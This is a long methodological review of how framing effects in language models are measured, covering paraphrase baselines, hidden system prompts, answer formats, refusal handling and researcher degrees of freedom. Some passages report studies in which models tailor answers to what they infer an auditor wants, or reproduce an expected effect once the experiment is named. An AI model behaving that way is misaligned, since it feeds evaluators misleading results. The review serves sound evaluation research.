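where KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum over the options of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*). JSD is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer doesn't flip, but JSD is 0.021. If it falls from 52% to 48%, the answer flips, but JSD is only 0.001. For each item, Yang and colleagues subtract the paraphrase's JSD from the targeted edit's, then test whether the average difference is above zero. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some developers, including Anthropic, don't provide.

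Neither measure records direction. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and says "yes" to 60 of them. A frame and a paraphrase each flip 15 answers, in this invented example:

| | Yes to no | No to yes | Flip rate | "Yes" answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 15 | 0 | 15% | 45 |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 7 | 15% | 59 |

The two flip rates are equal, but the frame lowered the share of "yes" answers by 15 points and the paraphrase lowered it by one. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all 15 of the frame's flips would go the same way is 1 in 16,384. If *u* answers change from yes to no and *v* change from no to yes among *N* items, the flip rate is (*u* + *v*)/*N*, while the share of "yes" answers changes by (*v* − *u*)/*N*. A framing effect is a difference in that share, which the flip rate can't measure. JSD doesn't show the direction of a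 change either, since it is the same whether a probability rises from 40% to 60% or falls from 60% to 40%.

When an edit can go in two opposite directions, Yang and colleagues add a regression:

Δᵢ = *β* *d*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the model's score for one answer on the edited version of item *i* minus its score on the baseline version, *d*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the edit, and *ε*ᵢ is the remaining variation. The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. Random changes in both directions average out, so *β* is close to zero unless the edit moves answers consistently.

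### Published findings against the new baseline

Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues, who had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models' medical decisions more than they influence human experts' decisions. The re-analysis used 100 cases, three yes-or-no questions about care and two Llama models. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests.

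After correcting for the number of tests, only five results were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. On whether the patient could manage at home, colourful language flipped 17 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did. No gender edit had a significant effect on either model. The gender edits also did not flip more answers than a simpler baseline, which put "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the unchanged case.

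Many researchers make a less demanding comparison, setting the framing effect against the variation in a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a general version of this comparison for free-text answers. They collect several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, then score how similar in meaning the answers are within the original set and across the two sets. To see whether chance could explain a difference, they pool all the answers, randomly divide them into two groups many times, and count how often a random division gives a difference as large. A small p-value means that altering the prompt changed the meaning of the answers, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary paraphrase would have changed them as much.

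That gap matters in the MedPerturb data. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and 14 showed effects larger than the variation from repeated sampling. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. Uncertain language, for example, exceeded the sampling baseline on every question with both models but never exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The drop may come partly from a change of method, because the sampling test used ten sampled answers per prompt, while the paraphrase test mainly used probabilities and was stricter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't estimate how much each difference contributed.

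They also checked that the method could detect an effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more than under paraphrasing. When they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question, four of the five measures showed no significant effect on the smaller model, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). The gender question is an easy test, since any usable method would detect an effect that changes nearly every answer.

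Yang and colleagues provide a better demonstration using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of the larger model's answers than paraphrasing did. In the regression, however, making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models (p far below 0.001). If a model were evenly split between the two professions, that drop would lower its probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were so confident about most biographies that the shift rarely changed the answer. The flip rate alone would not have shown that the bias was consistent in direction but had little effect on decisions.

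### An unsettled result on discrimination

The third re-analysis is harder to interpret. In DiscrimEval, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, race and gender vary. Yang and colleagues compared 14 profiles with a white, 60-year-old man across 70 scenarios. With the larger Llama model, changing the person's race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 profiles had a significant effect beyond the paraphrase baseline with either model.

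All of these tests measured the size of the change and ignored its direction, so they could miss a systematic effect. As in the invented example, if paraphrases push the answers up in some scenarios and down in others, a consistent push towards "yes" for one group can be no larger than the typical paraphrase effect. Yang and colleagues did not use the regression because each profile differs from a fixed reference in only one direction. A researcher could still run a simpler test by subtracting the paraphrase's change in log-odds from the profile's in each scenario, keeping the signs, and testing whether the average difference is zero.

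Without such a test, the result doesn't show that the Llama models treat the groups alike. It also doesn't contradict the original finding of discrimination, which was about Claude 2.0.

### Frames that exceed the baseline

Gender swaps are edits to a fact about a person. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, used a paraphrase baseline in an experiment on framing itself. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains moral dilemmas, medical triage decisions, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Each item has two options. The first kind of frame retells the scenario so that it emphasises particular values, the second describes one option's short-term consequences and the other's long-term ones, and the third describes one option more vividly. Each frame favours the option that the model had originally rejected. The average flip rates were:

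| Kind of frame | Llama-3.1-8B, frame | Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase | Mistral-7B, frame | Mistral-7B, paraphrase | Qwen2.5-7B, frame | Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% | 18.0% | 36.3% | 21.4% | 47.2% | 21.5% |
| Time | 30.2% | 23.3% | 23.0% | 15.9% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% | 18.5% | 8.6% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Frames about values and time flipped more answers than paraphrases did with every model, but vivid wording flipped no more than paraphrases did. Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6% under framing. The paraphrase rates in the table average about 18%, so a reader who saw only the framing figure would greatly overestimate the frames' effect.

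The averages also combine very different results. On medical triage, the time frame flipped 78.8% of Llama's answers, while paraphrases flipped 42.2%. On moral dilemmas, it flipped 11.5%, fewer than the 15.5% flipped by paraphrases. The comparison also depends on the measure used. When only flips with a large change in probability are counted, vivid wording caused more flips on average than paraphrasing. The rates were 9.2% and 1.0% with Llama, and the gaps were smaller with the other two models.

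A framing effect that exceeds the paraphrase baseline may still come from a change in the facts. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second description no longer says that the ideology is harmful, so a model that judges the post differently may be responding to that omission.

Other recent experiments found wider gaps. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested how models resolve two conflicting instructions of equal authority, such as opposing personality traits. It presented the conflict in three ways and compared the answers using total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to make two sets match. Across models, this distance averaged 0.244 to 0.339 between presentations and 0.023 to 0.075 between paraphrases. The paraphrases changed only the phrase that joined the two instructions,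 so part of the gap may come from the smaller edit. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing the setting in which a model is used significantly altered its decisions in 37% of comparisons, while rewording did so in 10%.

### Rewordings that are not harmless

The method depends on paraphrases that preserve meaning. In one example that Yang and colleagues present as a successful match, a patient describes "a somewhat intense ache" in the arms, and the paraphrase changes "somewhat" to "fairly", which suggests slightly stronger pain. A longer paraphrase of the same case, made to match colourful language, ends by asking "should I be worried or consider this urgent?", although the patient had only asked whether to be worried. The word "urgent" is relevant to whether someone should visit a clinic, so it could reasonably affect a model's answer.

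*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) used language models to make scientific findings sound more or less certain through minimal edits that kept the rest of the meaning the same. Counting tokens would not distinguish such an edit from a small paraphrase.

Paraphrasing can also damage a prompt. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tests whether shortening a model's earlier reasoning shortens what it writes next. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the earlier reasoning and kept it about the same length. The model's success rate fell from 68 of 69 tasks to 59 of 69, so the control was not harmless and could not isolate the effect of length.

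Yang and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can have a significant effect more often than a change of demographic group. They repeated an earlier study, Q-Pain, in which GPT-2 Large decided whether to give patients pain relief. The average probability of refusing treatment differed significantly in five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups. Paraphrases significantly changed that average in 18 of 28 comparisons, under the same correction for multiple tests. Adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed" changed it for all eight groups.

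Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-2 is sensitive to any change in the text. But these tests measured the average with positive and negative signs kept, so random shifts up and down would have tended to cancel out. The results suggest that the supposedly harmless edits pushed GPT-2's answers in a consistent direction, as a frame does.

If paraphrases carry frames of their own, the baseline is too high, and the targeted edit needs a larger effect to exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative. In a related objection to studies of prompt sensitivity, Elkins and Chun argue that if two paraphrases can legitimately be read differently, different answers to them are not evidence that the model has failed. A paraphrase baseline may therefore include some sensible responses to changes in meaning, as well as noise.

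*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) developed a way to offset the unintended changes that a language model makes when it rewrites text. The paper studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training, and used a language model to change one attribute of an answer, such as its sentiment. The language model rewrote each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. The paper compared these two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, so that both texts would have the rewriter's style. A framing experiment could do the same by turning a gain version into a loss version and back again. That would remove stray effects that both rewrites share, but not those that come with only one of the frames.

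### Reading a null result

A frame may have an effect even if it does not exceed the paraphrase baseline. With 100 cases, the tests on MedPerturb could miss sizeable differences. If paraphrases flip 6% of the answers, a frame has to flip about 18% to reach the corrected threshold, assuming the two sets of flips are unrelated. JSD is more sensitive, though the sample size still limits it. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, it reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

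The MedQA experiment was larger but still did not rule out an effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in flip rates, calculated from the p-value, runs from 2 points higher for paraphrases to 3 points higher for gender swaps. A larger model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did show a small difference, changing its answer in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase (p = 0.038). Its lower flip rate under paraphrasing made a small gender effect easier to detect.

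The baseline is also limited because each case had only one paraphrase for each edit. The distribution therefore mostly describes how different cases respond to one rewording each, and it can't show whether the frame is unusual among all the ways of wording a particular case. Yang and colleagues leave open how to define the full set of acceptable rewordings.

Researchers can also infer little about harm from a null result. If swapping a patient's gender changes the diagnosis in 15% of cases, those patients get a different diagnosis even if a paraphrase would have changed as many diagnoses. The comparison determines whether a researcher can attribute the changes to gender in particular. A hospital might reasonably refuse to use the model in either case.

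### A yardstick without a zero point

A researcher can test whether a frame changes answers more than ordinary rewording does by using a paraphrase baseline instead of a neutral prompt. Given two slanted prompts, the researcher paraphrases each one, measures how much the answers vary within each frame, and compares that variation with the gap between frames.

Harmless rewording can't show how a model would answer without a frame, because every paraphrase starts from an existing prompt and keeps its framing. In the disease problem, rewordings of the gain version, such as "200 people will survive", might keep the share choosing the sure option near 72%, and rewordings of the loss version might keep it near 22%. The gap between the frames would then clearly exceed the effect of rewording, but all the results would still come from framed prompts.

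## System prompts, answer formats and recognised tests as hidden parts of the baseline

Paraphrasing a question does not change the instructions that come before it, the list of permitted answers, or any description of the experiment in the model's training text. These conditions apply to neutral and slanted questions alike. If they shift every answer in the same direction, the baseline will change even if the gap between two frames does not.

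### An empty system prompt

Wang and Zhang left the system prompt empty for all 82 of their models, but some chat templates add text when the system prompt is empty. A chat template is the fixed layout in which software places a question before a chat model reads it, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. In the prompts printed in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the software for the Dream-7B models adds "You are a helpful assistant", while the software for the LLaDA-8B models adds no system message. Two models given the same question and nothing else can therefore read different prompts.

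Other templates add facts or settings. Llama's default template inserts a knowledge cutoff and a current date. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) removed both to make the prompts comparable across models. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the system message for OpenAI's gpt-oss models sets how much the model reasons, and the developer's own instructions go in a separate message. An experimenter who writes no instructions still gets some level of reasoning, and Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were far less sensitive to gain and loss framing.

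*Dating the Model* (2026) measured the effect of the inserted date on nine models and six datasets. Changing the date altered the models' scores and their ranking. In one comparison, the standard deviation of accuracy across dates was 0.78% of the average, or about half a point for a model that scores 70%. Six rewordings of the system prompt produced the same variation. An effect of that size could change the order of models with similar scores, but it is much smaller than most framing effects in this field.

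Developers can also add instructions that outside researchers never see. For this reason, Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, call their baseline "no added prompt". They gave seven models 60 short queries about public rules, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. An annotator then recorded which country's rules each answer described. In a second condition, the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant. Answer the question directly and concisely." In a third, it told the model to give only its single best answer. The main results for queries in English were:

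| Models | System prompt | US rules | Several countries | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-developed | None added | 29.2% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| US-developed | Helpful assistant | 30.0% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| US-developed | Single answer | 69.6% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Chinese-developed | None added | 16.1% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| Chinese-developed | Helpful assistant | 18.9% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Chinese-developed | Single answer | 81.1% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

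The "helpful assistant" prompt barely changed how often the models assumed US rules. But it more than halved the share of answers from Chinese-developed models that compared several countries, and most of those comparisons became general answers. The request to be concise may have caused this, since a comparison takes more space. Whether the empty prompt and the standard one are interchangeable depends on what the researcher is measuring.

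Commercial chatbots usually run with much longer system prompts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for unintended behaviour in Claude models, in which failure rates dropped sharply when the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for those models were added. A test with an empty prompt would therefore have overstated how often Claude's users see these failures. By contrast, *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories about a user, found no systematic difference between system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but it compared them on only 50 samples and did not include an empty prompt.

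Emptying the system prompt doesn't remove the assistant role, because developers train chat models to answer as assistants. An experimenter could avoid the role by testing a base model, which has learned only to continue text, but few people use base models for advice.

### Forced choice and open answers

Wang and Suresh's single-answer condition resembles a forced choice, which requires the model to pick one of the listed options. Both rule out a comparison, and a strict forced choice also rules out a refusal or "it depends". Wang and Suresh's figures suggest that this pressure does more than reveal the answer the model was leaning towards. Among answers from US-developed models that used a single country's rules, 95.9% used US rules with no added prompt, but only 75.9% did when the model had to give one answer. For Chinese-developed models, the share using US rules rose from 63.0% to 89.6%.

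Some experiments don't let the model do anything except choose one of the given options. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the system prompt limits the model's vocabulary to A or B and forbids answers that begin with "I cannot". Readers therefore can't tell from the results whether the model had a firm preference or would otherwise have declined to choose.

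Researchers raised this problem early in the debate over political bias. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models often took different positions in multiple-choice tests than in open answers. *MillStone* (2025), which reviews the work, adds that small rewordings that kept the meaning were also a problem.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, goes further and suggests that the format may have created the left lean found with questionnaires. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and in another sentence called Medicare for All a disaster. The Instruct version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and set out arguments on each side. Tam reports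 that its output was balanced on every political prompt.

A questionnaire that makes a model agree or disagree doesn't allow a balanced answer. The model's fallback choices may match the positions that the questionnaire codes as liberal, and a model that writes even-handedly will then score as left-leaning. Tam did not give Llama a questionnaire, so the study shows only that the model wrote balanced answers, not that a questionnaire would give it a left-leaning score. The study also covers only one small model, and Tam illustrates the balance with examples instead of having readers from both parties rate it.

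Tam also placed the model's internal activity on a scale built from tweets by members of Congress, where positive scores are Republican. The Instruct version averaged 0.169, to the right of the average Republican tweet (0.080), even though its text was balanced. Tam attributes about two thirds of that score to the collection of tweets and much of the rest to a formal, list-like style. A score of zero on an internal scale is therefore no more certain to be neutral than wording that seems neutral.

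Scores from an actual questionnaire fit Tam's explanation poorly. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six larger models the Political Compass Test, which has no middle option. Strong answers score 2 and mild ones score 1, and left-wing answers are negative. A model pushed out of a balanced position would presumably choose mild answers, which can't average below −1. Five of the six models averaged between −1.10 and −1.23, so they must have given some strong answers. The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged −0.42, which mild answers alone could produce.

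Models also lean to one side in open-ended text. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including the Llama model that Tam studied, on requests for help with writing. Across 212 neutrally worded issues, the Llama model's texts were mostly neutral on 55, mostly favourable on at least 57 and mostly unfavourable on at least 43. Some of these issues, such as domestic violence, are not controversial. But the researchers could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on all but three of them.

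Other work on open text has found similar results. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews one study in which readers perceived a left slant in models' answers and another in which generated text resembled the language of Democratic members of Congress more than that of Republicans. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers pleased liberals more than conservatives.

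Open text is not a neutral format either. A request for an essay or a rap gives a model less reason to list both sides than an unfinished sentence does. IssueBench also names issues with phrases such as "the reduction of carbon emissions", and Chalkidis found that such phrases can produce a lean by themselves. Still, a forced choice can't cause a lean in texts written without one. Tam's explanation may account for part of the questionnaire results, especially for some models, but not for the whole pattern.

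There is also no standard correction for answer format, because its effect varies. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' multiple-choice answers approached random choice after a correction for order and labels, and another in which cultural effects grew stronger without fixed options. A third study it cites found fairly consistent answers across formats. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Mistral model was the most biased of three models with closed answers and the least biased with open ones. This change was larger than any effect of answer order.

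### Order and labels

Answer order can still matter within a multiple-choice format. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran five experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged similarity. They varied the order of the options, their labels, the framing of the question and the request for a justification. The designs were full factorial, so they included every combination of these features, which would take 16 prompts if each feature had two versions.

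The models favoured options because of their position and labels, and the framing and the justification changed the size of both biases. An experimenter therefore can't measure the order bias once and subtract it from every later result. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not help. Unusual labels weakened the label bias but made GPT-4's order bias worse.

Averaging over all the combinations removed both biases. If an option gains *b* points when it comes first and loses *b* points when it comes second, its average across the two orders is its share without the bias. This works because the two orders are exact mirror images. Gain and loss wordings may not be, so their average may not match a neutral baseline.

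### Tests that a model can recognise

A list of lettered options can also suggest that the question is part of a test. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind their survey questions, 94% of 353 responses named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer this person wanted to the 30 most partisan questions, the models picked the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time.

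When the prompt did not describe the asker, the models' answers to 500 partisan questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker identified as a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default prompt is not neutral and that the left lean it produces partly reflects the models' predictions of what an auditor wants.

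The first conclusion is easier to accept than the second. The answer a model names as "wanted" may be the one it was about to give anyway. The preamble "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can also be read as an instruction to answer like a Republican. Most importantly, replacing the unnamed asker with a student, a retiree or an ordinary American shifted the answers by at most 0.035 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative. If the left lean were mainly a response to an academic auditor, changing the asker to a retiree should have reduced it more.

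Some prompts identify the test outright. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B gain and loss versions of a choice between a sure option and a gamble. In the named condition, the system prompt stated which psychological effect was under study. In the blind condition, it presented the same choice as a routine task. Bose used the textbook disease-outbreak scenario and an invented one about a logistics failure.

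Bose also varied a sentence about the model's personality. Some prompts had none, and others described the model as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". The table gives the share choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, based on 154 to 160 usable answers per condition:

| Scenario | System prompt | No personality sentence | Sceptical personality |
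|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Blind | 0.020 | 0.037 |
| Disease | Named | 0.619 | −0.319 |
| Invented | Blind | 0.019 | −0.144 |
| Invented | Named | 0.787 | −0.456 |

When the prompt named the experiment and gave no personality, the model chose the sure programme for the disease 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model chose the sure programme almost every time under both wordings.

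The name may have helped the model recognise a famous experiment and reproduce the expected result. It may also have worked as an instruction, since the model could infer from a mention of framing what should happen. Testing a wrong name could have separated these explanations, but Bose did not do this. The model is unlikely to have produced the effect by recalling Tversky and Kahneman's exact figures, because the effect was larger in the invented scenario.

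The sceptical personality had a different effect on the baseline. In the blind disease scenario, the share choosing the sure option fell from nearly 100% to about 50% under both wordings, while the framing effect stayed close to zero. A researcher who reported only the framing effects, 0.020 and 0.037, would have missed this change. A weak framing effect has little room to show when nearly every answer is the same. At about 50% there was plenty of room, and the effect was still very small.

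Each row of the table is based on one scenario and one model, so the difference between the disease and invented scenarios may come from details of those two texts. Chandramouli and Gernand found large framing effects in models that received only the scenario and were told nothing about the experiment. Bose's result shows that naming the test can create a framing effect, but not that most published framing effects arose this way.

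### Refusals and missing answers

Refusals create a further choice, because the experimenter has to decide what to do with them. Suppose a neutral condition has two questions, each asked 100 times. On the first, the model picks option A 90 times and option B 10 times. On the second, it picks each option 10 times and refuses 80 times. Suppose also that A's share is 80% under one frame and 60% under the other, with no refusals. This invented example gives three different baselines:

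| Rule for refusals | Baseline share of A | Part due to first frame | Part due to second frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them in the total | 100/200 = 50% | 30 points | −10 points |
| Retry until the model answers | 140/200 = 70% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Drop them | 100/120 = 83% | −3 points | 23 points |

The retry row assumes that answers to the second question keep splitting evenly between A and B. The rule for handling refusals determines which frame seems responsible. Dropping refusals gives the first question more weight because it has more usable answers. Retrying restores equal weight but treats the few answers to the second question as typical of the model. The baseline would be 90% if the model would have chosen A every time it refused, and 50% if it would have chosen B.

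The way researchers count empty replies can change a result. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.2 returned 136 empty replies. The average share of its answers that named no brand was 2.0% in the main analysis, 1.3% when the researchers dropped the affected prompts, and 12.5% when they counted empty replies as answers without a brand.

The system prompt affects how many answers go missing. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models fixed sets of requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Refusals made up 20.8% of responses under prompts that emphasised refusing and 15.5% under the others. To find out whether the models had become better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, they calculated two quantities:

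*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d*′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower *c* means it refuses more of both. The system prompt had a much larger effect on *c*, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 under prompts that emphasised refusing. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, close to the average, this drop in *c* raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

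Refusal rates can also differ between an experiment's conditions. In another of Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between its own group and another. In the textbook version, with the experiment named, it refused 23.8% of the time without a personality sentence and no more than 2.5% of the time with either of two such sentences. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable replies, because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones.

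### What to report with a baseline

Readers need the full text that the model received after the software applied the template, including any default system message and date. Researchers can't supply hidden instructions that a developer may have added, but they can give the model version, the settings, the test date and whether they used an API or a consumer product. They should also print the answer options in every order used, and state whether the prompt allowed a qualified answer and whether it named or copied a known experiment.

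The results should include the share choosing each option in each condition, because the difference between two frames would not show a fall from 100% to 50% in both. They should also give separate counts of refusals, empty replies and unreadable replies for each condition, taken before any retries, so that readers can recalculate the baseline under a different rule for handling them.

A claim about a model's default view needs evidence from more than one setting. A researcher could repeat the neutral question with an ordinary assistant prompt and with open-ended answers. If the baseline stays near 70%, the claim has some support. If it ranges from 50% to 95%, the researcher should report each figure with its setting.

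## How choosing among defensible prompts produces false findings

When a baseline ranges from 50% to 95% across settings, a researcher can report every figure or only one. There are good arguments for each setting, so a reader who sees one figure has no reason to suspect that others exist.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. These are defensible decisions about design, analysis and reporting that a researcher can make after seeing results, such as when to stop collecting data or which conditions to compare. To measure how often these decisions produce false positives, they simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, usually with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. A single planned test would be significant 5% of the time.

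| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions, or keep them all | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

The fourth row could describe a framing experiment with a baseline. Such an experiment has three conditions (frame A, neutral and frame B), and the researcher can compare any two of them or look for a trend across all three. Adding a neutral condition to a two-frame experiment can therefore more than double the risk of a false finding, unless the researcher chooses one comparison beforehand.

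Simmons and colleagues also produced an absurd finding with real students. Going by dates of birth, those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). The first version of the report left out a third group, which had heard a children's song. It also left out that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, and that the difference was not significant without adjusting for the age of the students' fathers (p = 0.33).

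### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem in those simulations can affect researchers who run only one test, as well as those who try many and publish whatever works. They write the test as *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), where *y* is the data and *φ* stands for choices such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. A p-value is valid if the researcher would have made the same choices whatever the data looked like. If different data would have led to a different test, the p-value is too small, even if the researcher ran only one test.

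One of Gelman and Loken's examples involves the choice of baseline in two 2013 psychology studies that looked for effects of the menstrual cycle. Beall and Tracy compared the colour of women's clothes on days 6 to 14 with all other days, while Durante and colleagues compared women's politics on days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. Both teams reported significant results. Gelman and Loken suggest that if many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have switched to the narrower comparison and felt that they were just following the literature.

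Researchers can also bias a neutral baseline by rechecking the prompt only when its result looks odd. Suppose a model chooses the sure option 80% of the time under a neutral version of the disease problem, compared with 72% under gain wording. The researcher finds this odd, rereads the prompt, notices a slanted word and rewrites the sentence. If the figure had been 47%, the researcher would not have reread the prompt. Each decision is sensible, but together they favour baselines that fall between the results for the two frames.

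Gelman and Loken say that choosing among defensible analyses would matter much less with large effects, large samples and little measurement error. Experiments on language models often have the first two, but a large sample of answers to one prompt still tests only one wording.

### The arithmetic of selection

If a researcher tests *k* independent wordings of a frame that has no effect, each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false finding is:

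1 − 0.95^*k*

If the wordings have no real effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 23% for five wordings and 64% for 20. If the researcher accepts only results in the predicted direction, the chance for 20 wordings is still 40%. Wordings tested on the same model and questions tend to give related results, which lowers these probabilities. Requiring a p-value below 0.0025 would reduce the risk for 20 tests to about 5%, but a reader can ask for this stricter threshold only if the paper mentions all 20. Simmons and colleagues reject such corrections as a general remedy because nobody can say how many choices to count.

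Choosing the neutral wording whose result is furthest from the frame's exaggerates the frame's effect. Suppose a researcher has five equally defensible neutral wordings, and the share of the model's answers choosing some option varies across them, following a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If the frame under study lowers that share, the neutral wording furthest from it is the one with the highest share. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing that wording moves the baseline from *μ* to about *μ* + 1.16*σ* on average. The average shift is 0.56*σ* with two candidates and 1.87*σ* with 20.

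For example, suppose the share is 70% under frame A and 30% under frame B, and the neutral wordings average 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The gap between the frames is 40 points whichever baseline is used, and measured from the average, each frame accounts for 20 of them. If the researcher instead uses the neutral wording with the highest share, about 59%, frame B seems to account for 29 points and frame A for 11. A researcher with the opposite hypothesis could reverse those figures by using the wording with the lowest share.

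### Why more samples per prompt do not help

The measured share for a neutral wording varies for two reasons, the wording itself and the luck of the draw. If *p* is the true share for that wording and *n* is the number of runs, the variance of the measured share across wordings is approximately:

*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

More runs shrink only the second term, the sampling error. In the example above, with 30 runs per wording, the combined standard deviation is about 12 points, and choosing the highest of five measured shares raises the recorded baseline by 14 points on average. With 3,000 runs per wording, that choice still raises the baseline by 9 points, but the reported margin of error falls from about 18 points to 2, which makes the biased baseline look much more reliable.

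Running each prompt more times can even produce more false findings. Suppose a frame has no effect on average, but incidental differences between one framed prompt and one neutral prompt push their results apart by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With shares near one half, a test at the 5% level gives a significant result about 10% of the time with 30 runs of each prompt, and about 75% of the time with 3,000. The two prompts do get different answers, but it is a mistake to attribute the difference to the frame.

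### Many choices at little cost

Wording is only one of the choices a researcher makes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 of these choices in seven groups. The right-hand column of the table below applies each group to a neutral baseline.

| Group | Some of the choices | Possible effect on a neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, temperature, limit on reasoning | A low temperature can turn 55% into 100% |
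| Surroundings | Memory, tools, system message | A line about being concise can remove balanced answers |
| Prompt | Wording, examples, order of instructions | Each candidate wording gives its own figure |
| Design | Tasks, scenarios, number of runs | Leaving out one odd scenario moves the average |
| Responses | Parsing, refusals, retries | Dropping refusals can raise a share from 50% to 83% |
| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test | Averaging by model or by answer can give different results |
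| Reporting | Omitted models and prompts, undisclosed pilots | Readers see one neutral wording out of several |

An experiment with twelve possible wordings, six models, three temperatures, three rules for refusals and two outcome measures can be run and analyzed in 1,296 ways. Vaccaro ran a large set of such versions for a bias other than framing, and the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show.

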